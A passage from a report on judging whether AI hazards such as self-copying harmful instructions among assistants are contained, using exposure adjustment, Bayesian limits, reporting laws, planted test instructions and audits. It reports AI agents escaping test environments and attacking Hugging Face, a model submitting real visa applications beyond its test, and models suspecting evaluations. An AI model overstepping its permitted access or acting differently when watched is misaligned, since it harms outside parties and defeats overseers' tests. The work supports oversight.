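| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled. Harm per conversation therefore fell, so Mengesha and colleagues classed the hazard as mitigating.

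The exposure figure is based on a single measurement, the 0.15% that OpenAI published in October 2025. The calculation applies this rate to every week of both years and to every company's chatbots, so the threefold growth reflects only growth in users. This method could not detect a change in how often users raise the subject. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result.

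Harm per conversation does not depend on the number of users, only on the assumed harmful share, which was 60% in 2024 and about a third in 2025. These shares come from OpenAI's tests, which used conversations chosen to provoke bad responses. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Under the assumed shares, harmful responses became 87% less common between GPT-4o and the October 2025 model. Clinicians who graded responses to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found a 52% reduction. If that smaller reduction had applied from August, the 2025 total would be about 5.3 million.

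On the same inputs, the estimated number of harmful conversations fell from roughly 650,000 in July 2025 to 130,000 in December. Yearly totals hide this fall, since the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

They gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, which is easy to misread as a probability. They assumed that each harm estimate was probably right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5, and then drew many random values from those ranges. With the published inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and barely changes in the rest. To discount for disagreement about direction, the method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, divides the remaining 68% between mitigating and escalating, and assigns everything else to "unclassifiable".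 This gives escalating a weight of 9.8% and unclassifiable 31.6%.

The ranges are rough judgments. If the harm estimates were accurate only to within a factor of 3, the weight for mitigating would fall to about 39%. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out, so the uncertainty that matters is in the response shares.

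Results are firmer where the data are better. For self-driving cars, where federal crash reports measure harm directly, the weight for mitigating was 91%. For deepfake investment scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies, the result was unclassifiable because attackers don't report failed attempts, so nobody knows the exposure.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares incidents with use across advanced AI as a whole. From 2023 to 2025, its incident index grew 3.8-fold and its usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. This rate still fell in 44 of 45 variations that left out one or two data sources, but the size of the fall depended heavily on which measures were compared. AI Incident Database entries per dollar of business spending on AI models fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025, while OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only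 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The incident index also mixes lawsuits and banned accounts with harms that happened, so it cannot show whether any particular hazard became safer.

### Why waiting stops helping

Adjusting for exposure accounts for growth in use, but a new model or tool can also turn a contained hazard into an uncontained one. Suppose such changes occur at random at rate ν, and an uncontained hazard takes off at rate θ, as before. Let p be the probability that the hazard is uncontained, given that the record has stayed quiet.

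Over a short time dt, a contained hazard becomes uncontained with probability ν dt. This raises p by ν(1 − p)dt. Over the same time, an uncontained hazard would have taken off with probability θ dt, so the continued quiet is slight evidence of containment. By Bayes' rule it lowers p by θp(1 − p)dt. Combining the two gives

dp/dt = (1 − p)(ν − θp)

When ν is smaller than θ, p settles at ν/θ, because it stops changing once θp equals ν. When ν is at least θ, containment breaks down at least as fast as quiet can provide evidence of containment, and p tends to one.

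For the invented hazard, θ is 0.2 a month. The table shows where p settles.

| Average time between changes that undo containment | Long-run value of p |
|---|---|
| 5 months or less | 100% |
| 12 months | 42% |
| 24 months | 21% |
| 100 months | 5% |
| 500 months | 1% |

With one such change every 24 months, someone who starts with a 50% probability that the hazard is not contained reaches 25% after 15 quiet months, instead of the 5% they would reach if nothing changed. Their estimate never falls below 21%, however long the quiet lasts. Someone who starts at 10% should become more worried as the quiet continues, reaching 20% after the same 15 months.

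The chance of an outbreak also has a floor. Once p has settled, take-offs occur at a rate of θ × ν/θ = ν. With one change every 24 months, the chance of a take-off in the next year is therefore about 39%, however long the record has been quiet. More introductions would lower p by exposing broken containment sooner, but they would not make take-offs rarer.

The equation assumes that changes only undo containment. If other changes restored it as often, p would settle at about 17% instead of 21%. Nobody appears to have estimated ν for a real AI hazard, so these values only illustrate how the limit works.

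Statisticians study a wider class of such questions, called disorder problems, in which a random process changes at an unknown moment. *The disorder problem for compound Poisson processes with exponential jumps* addresses how to set an alarm that best balances false alarms against detection delay. *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* covers changes in the rate of countable events when the new rate is uncertain. The limit derived here applies to a special case with no take-offs before the change, so the first take-off reveals the change.

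### When an earlier model's record still counts

New versions of a model can appear quickly. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, seven weeks after the August 15 version, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Between those two versions, the share of acceptable responses in an automated test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide rose from 77% to 91%. In 2026, the large outbreak among OpenAI's test agents began less than four weeks after the company started training its "highly persistent" model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the full cycle of developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use at about eight months.

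At ten introductions a month, a version that lasts seven weeks has about 16 introductions and one that lasts eight months has about 80. Both fall short of the 150 needed to count the invented hazard as contained. If each version started again from even odds, the probability that the hazard was uncontained would fall only to 42% after seven weeks and 17% after eight months. To claim containment at the 5% level, a developer therefore has to use evidence from earlier versions.

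There is a reasonable case for counting the record of earlier models. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that assessors can use the past behavior of similar software as evidence. Many safeguards are also separate from the model. If a filter stops assistants from copying instructions out of shared documents, and both the filter and the documents stay the same, the filter's record remains relevant when the model changes. Evidence about a model's own tendency to refuse harmful instructions transfers less well, because retraining can change that tendency.

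The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a limited form of this reasoning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have outside experts evaluate a model unless it is already "proven comparably safe" or they cannot find suitable evaluators. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sister models together, demonstrates the safety of one and applies similar safeguards to another. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the comparison relies partly on benchmark results. Similar scores are weak evidence about spread, though, because models that answer test questions equally well can differ in how readily they pass on a harmful instruction.

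The case against pooling is that new versions have new abilities, tools and users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow more than 13-fold over a 15-month record. The paper argues that past losses will therefore lag behind current risk. The shift in deepfake incidents after better tools appeared suggests that an old record may be a poor guide to a new capability.

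The disagreement depends on how likely an update is to undo containment. If updates come every seven weeks and containment fails once every 24 months, about one update in 15 undoes it. If a long quiet record has brought p, the probability that the hazard is uncontained, down to 5%, an ordinary update raises it to about 11%. Returning to 5% then takes four and a half quiet months, during which two more updates arrive. If a major release adds tools that give it an even chance of undoing containment, p rises to about 52%, and the developer needs another 15 quiet months to return to 5%. Pooling the quiet record across small updates is therefore defensible, but a major release can cancel almost all of the earlier evidence.

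Zhao recommends stating, with every reliability claim, the version it covers, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment. A new model, system prompt, filter or way of routing requests changes the service. New users change the demands on it, and a new grading method changes only the measurement. Each kind of change needs a different check. Zhao also suggests light monitoring between full assessments, because repeating them for every release would be expensive.

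A company that releases new versions often can still support modest claims about each one. In Zhao's example, a company wants 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. About 120 representative conversations without a serious failure would be enough, and a busy service could collect that many for every version.

Partial pooling is a compromise in which each group's estimate draws partly on data from the other groups. Zhao proposes it for small groups of users, and a developer could extend it to successive versions. But the right amount of pooling depends on how much the versions differ, and the developer cannot learn that from a series of versions with no incidents. The developer would have to assume how much they differ or measure it with tests.

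### Monitoring a hidden state

Some recent systems treat risk as a hidden state that changes over time and continuously update their estimate of it. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) does this for AI agents. An analyst lists the possible states in advance and sets the probability of moving from one to another. At each step, the method adjusts its probabilities for possible changes of state. A language model then reads the latest evidence and assigns a probability to each state, and a Bayesian calculation combines these with the adjusted probabilities. If the only states are contained and uncontained and the evidence is a quiet month, the standard version of this calculation again gives the limit ν/θ.

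Dixon fixes the chances of moving between states in advance, which amounts to assuming a value for ν. The demonstration also covers stock-market conditions from 2021 to 2025, not AI incidents, so it does not show that a language model can recognize an uncontained AI hazard.

Dixon proposes measuring how well a safeguard works by the percentage fall in incidents after it is introduced, so a fall from 100 to 20 gives 80%. This would mislead anyone with a quiet record, because it ignores how much use has grown and how long the record lasts. If use triples and the count stays at 100, the measure is zero, although incidents per use have fallen by two thirds. If no incidents follow the safeguard, the measure is 100%, which Dixon defines as perfect mitigation, even if only a week has passed.

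Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use a system's inputs and actions instead of incident reports. Their model predicts each interaction and measures how far the real one differs from the prediction. It then estimates whether the difference reflects a passing change in the interaction or a lasting change in the risk from the system's data, hardware or model. This could provide evidence even on days without incidents.

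The approach has two weaknesses for judging containment. It assumes that the underlying risks change slowly compared with the interactions, but a new release can change them overnight. The basic version also doesn't model interactions among several AI systems, which is where R arises, though Banerjee and Raju say that others could add a component for this. Their guarantees depend on well-calibrated risk estimates, and someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how much is acceptable.

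A working monitor would be better than waiting alone because the absence of alerts would also be evidence against an uncontained hazard. Suppose the monitor detects an uncontained hazard at a rate δ, before any take-off. If there are no alerts or incidents, p settles at ν/(θ + δ). If detection takes a month on average, p settles at 3.5% instead of 21%, and the chance of a take-off in the coming month falls from about 4% to 0.7%. If the monitor cannot recognize the hazard, δ is zero and p still settles at 21%.

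## What developers and regulators can check besides the passing of time

A quiet record takes a long time to build because introductions are infrequent and most incidents never become public. Developers can run tests instead of waiting for incidents, and they can check internal records that outsiders don't see. Regulators can require some of this information, but current reporting laws focus on severe harm and miss most of the small incidents needed for the calculation.

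### What the law requires

Four sets of rules matter most for the companies that build the largest models.

| Rule | Applies from | Reports go to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
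| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | August 2025 | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | August 2026 in the original timetable | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report deaths or injuries caused by a stolen, altered or uncontrolled model. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The only event they must report without such harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. METR notes that deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

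The threshold is high. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that, in the state's view, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet it. An outbreak among agents that fades without hurting anyone will therefore hardly ever qualify.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it uses California's definition of an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what a report must contain, which is the same in California: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither state requires reports to include how much people used the system or whether an earlier incident caused this one, so even a complete set of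 reports would not be enough to estimate a rate or R. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a similar one in Illinois.

The EU's broader definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but still excludes near misses. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with Article 55, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 73 depends on the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

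No official count of reports under any of these rules appears to be public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state's reporting portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, gives no totals. From January 2027, California must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated figures. If the first summary lists no incidents, that would be weak evidence of containment, because the largest known outbreak among AI agents would not have counted as one.

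California may broaden its AI safety rules. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. The legislature would have to act on these recommendations. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

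### What developers know and outsiders don't

Developers have, or could collect, most of the data that the public record lacks. Usage totals measure exposure. Alerts from abuse filters can reveal introductions that a safeguard stopped before they did harm. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep agents' activity logs, details of the tools they used and documentation of the system, and give investigators access on request. Logs showing which agent read which file can link incidents to each other. Public databases rarely contain any of this, partly because it may be private or commercially sensitive.

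Developers disclose some small incidents voluntarily. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. This is the kind of incident the calculation needs, because it started independently and apparently led to nothing further, but it falls outside the definitions in all four sets of rules.

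The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents. If the disclosure process covers minor events, it could supply some of the missing numbers.

Voluntary disclosure is otherwise patchy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to US securities regulators and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Securities law requires companies to disclose what investors need to know, so they have no reason to report a harmless event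 that matters to an epidemiologist.

Developers can also miss incidents in their own systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say that after the Hugging Face attack, AI companies quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The evidence was presumably already in their logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a count of monitor alerts alone would have missed those.

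For some hazards, no developer has the logs. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The company that released such a model would not normally see what the model did on someone else's computer.

Outside evaluators now have more access than before. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information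 and ask for delays.

These arrangements could let an outsider confirm the number of introductions without the logs being published. Limits on publication matter less for these totals than for technical details, but a delay of a few months could leave a regulator relying on a quiet record after new incidents have occurred.

### Planting introductions and tracing them

A developer can create introductions instead of waiting for them. The invented hazard, in which AI assistants pass on harmful instructions, needs 150 introductions, which take 15 months at ten a month. Suppose the developer also plants 40 harmless instructions a month, each with a unique code, that do nothing except copy themselves. If the planted instructions spread as readily as real ones, the wait falls to 3 months. If they are only half as likely to take off, each counts as half an introduction and the wait is 5 months.

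Even a harmless test instruction could spread widely, so the developer would need a way to find and delete every copy of it. Testing in a separate replica of the system is safer but less informative, because a replica with 30 assistants cannot show what happens when thousands read the same document.

Testers can also use planted instructions to measure R directly, because the codes let them trace which assistant passed an instruction to which. Suppose they follow 100 assistants that have picked up planted instructions and find that each passes them to 0.5 others on average. If R were 1 and spread were very uneven (k = 0.1), an average that low would occur only about 4% of the time, and less often if R were higher. By comparison, ruling out even an R of 1.1 by counting faded chains takes 176 introductions.

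Tracing is more efficient than counting faded chains because it uses how many others each assistant infects, not just whether a chain took off. But testers must choose the 100 assistants in advance and keep any whose chains take off, because counting only the chains that die out makes R look too low. The result also depends on k. If k were 0.05, an average of 0.5 or less would occur about 12% of the time at an R of one, so testers would need a larger sample.

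Developers can trace real incidents in the same way if their logs are good enough. Missing links make the estimate too low, so planted instructions are a useful check. If investigators can reconstruct only 70% of the links they know exist, they will probably miss at least 30% of the real ones.

### Auditing logs for missing incidents

Auditors can estimate the reporting fraction without relying on the press by reading a random sample of sessions. Suppose an AI service has had 5 million sessions and its incident record contains 100 cases of one harm. Auditors read 20,000 randomly chosen sessions and find 8 cases. That implies about 2,000 cases in total and a reporting fraction of about 5%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 8 cases, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 12%. Even at the upper end, a regulator could conclude that the record misses most cases of the harm.

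A study cited in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US regulator's reporting systems. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Nobody has published a comparable figure for any AI hazard as a whole. If the industry had one, interpreting an empty incident record would take far less guesswork.

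Random audits work poorly for very rare harms. If a harm occurs in one session in a million, a sample of 20,000 will almost certainly contain none. Auditors would have to sample more heavily from sessions a filter had marked as suspicious, then correct the estimated total for the uneven sampling. They would also have to check some unmarked sessions for harms the filter does not recognize. Reading users' conversations also raises privacy problems, which is one reason for developers to let a few trusted auditors read them instead of releasing the data.

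Developers and regulators can also test whether anyone would notice an outbreak taking off. If staff insert 60 simulated outbreaks into the monitoring system and the response team catches all 60, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the chance of missing one, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to outbreaks like the simulated ones.

### Testing the safeguard itself

A developer may not need to measure R with the safeguard in place if it knows R without the safeguard. If a filter blocks a share b of transmissions at random, R falls to (1 − b)R. Containment then requires

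b > 1 − 1/R

Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate how many people need vaccination. The highest early R in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations was 2.12, so a filter would have to block more than 53% of transmissions. *AgentWorm* projects an R0 of 21 to 32, which would raise that threshold to between 95% and 97%.

The weak assumption is that a filter stops instructions at random. Suppose a filter stops 90% of test instructions because it catches nine common types and misses the tenth completely. An instruction of the tenth type and all its copies would spread as though there were no filter. Testers should therefore report results for each type of instruction and look for the type the filter stops least often. They also need to give attackers time to adapt, as in the attack on GPT-5.6 Luna.

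Testing the safeguard is probably the fastest of these checks, because it doesn't require real incidents or a full network of assistants. It is also the easiest to repeat after an update.

### When a model suspects a test

All staged tests rely on a model behaving as it would in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

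A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, so the figure does not show that 96% of the results were invalid. In the worst case, though, a model that suspects a test never passes on a planted instruction. If it suspected 96% of the 40 planted each month, only 1.6 of them would provide any evidence, and the wait for the invented hazard would be about 13 months instead of 3. The planned tests would add almost no evidence, even though the record would show dozens of clean results every month.

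The loss for planted instructions may be smaller than the institute's figure, which comes from alignment evaluations. A planted document can sit among real files that an assistant reads during real work. Developers could estimate the loss by comparing how often assistants copy planted instructions with how often they copy real ones in the logs. If assistants copy the real ones more often, results from the planted ones should be given less weight.

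Audits of past sessions largely avoid the problem of models recognizing staged tests, because the sessions come from ordinary use. A model might behave well whenever it thinks someone could be watching, but then it would also behave well in ordinary use, at least for as long as it thought so. Finding rare events takes longer with audits than with tests, so a developer needs both. A disagreement between them would be important evidence that the tests are unreliable.

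### What a containment claim should state

A claim that a hazard is "under control" is hard to check unless the developer says what evidence would count against it. The table lists proposed contents for such a claim, combining the calculations with practices from public health. No law or standard appears to require all of them. The figures in the example are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
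| Hazard and boundary | Harmful instructions that AI assistants copy through shared documents within one company's service |
| Smallest take-off probability excluded | 2%, at 95% confidence, where a take-off means at least 100 linked incidents |
| Introductions seen | 160, all of which died out: 40 real and 120 planted |
| Reporting fraction | About 5% of single incidents, from a random audit; at least 95% of take-offs, from simulated outbreaks |
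| Changes since the record began | Two small model updates, 20% more assistants, no new tools, same filter |
| Grounds for withdrawing the claim | A chain of more than 20 incidents, a new way to share files, or an audit that finds an unrecorded cluster |

The example requires 160 introductions instead of 150 because the developer might miss up to 5% of take-offs. It also counts planted instructions as equal to real ones, which the developer would have to justify. If each planted instruction counted as half an introduction, the total would be only 100, and the chance that an uncontained hazard would leave a quiet record would rise from 5% to about 15%.

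The last row may be the most useful. Nobody had agreed beforehand what number of MERS cases would show sustained spread, so the spike of April 2014 was open to several explanations. A developer that states beforehand what cluster size will trigger action cannot easily dismiss a large cluster as a special case. The trigger should be well below the size of a take-off, to leave time to act, but large enough that ordinary fading chains seldom reach it.

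In a claim about independent failures, the amount of use and an upper limit on the failure rate would replace introductions and take-offs. A claim about a shared flaw would have to include the conditions that the tests covered.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state could ask for these six items in that summary. It would then receive regular evidence about hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Because the summaries are confidential, companies would have less reason to leave out unfavorable numbers.

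### The costs of waiting and of a wrong all-clear

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI's new security measures for training and testing models took substantial engineering work and computing power and, in the company's words, caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger controls. The company still asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. One expert told Fortune that such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors might struggle to afford compliance.

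Wrongly declaring a hazard contained can harm other people as well as the developer. In early July 2026, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem with its test agents, but days later they attacked another company. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

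A developer that bears all the losses from a delay but only part of the losses from an outbreak will set its threshold using a smaller L, the ratio of outbreak losses to delay losses, than the public would. Lawsuits and fines bring its choice closer to the public's. SB 53's penalties may be too small to have much effect, since they are capped at $1 million per violation.

Penalties can also make the evidence worse. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely work both for learning about safety and for holding companies accountable, because people who fear punishment are less willing to report what went wrong. The small incidents that the calculation depends on are the easiest to hide. Wei and Heim suggest using a separate system for each purpose. Regulators could, for example, promise not to penalize a company for the minor incidents it reports, but punish it for hiding serious ones.

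Legislators face a similar problem. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. That works only if the law gathers the right evidence, and a threshold that excludes the Hugging Face attack makes this harder.

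Active checks make disagreement about the harm of an outbreak matter less. With even starting odds, a known take-off probability of 2% and ten introductions a month, the record must stay quiet for 23 months if L is 100 and 35 months if L is 1,000. If planted introductions raise the total to 50 a month, those waits fall to about 5 and 7 months. A developer and a regulator whose estimates of the harm differ tenfold would then disagree about the wait by roughly ten weeks instead of a year.
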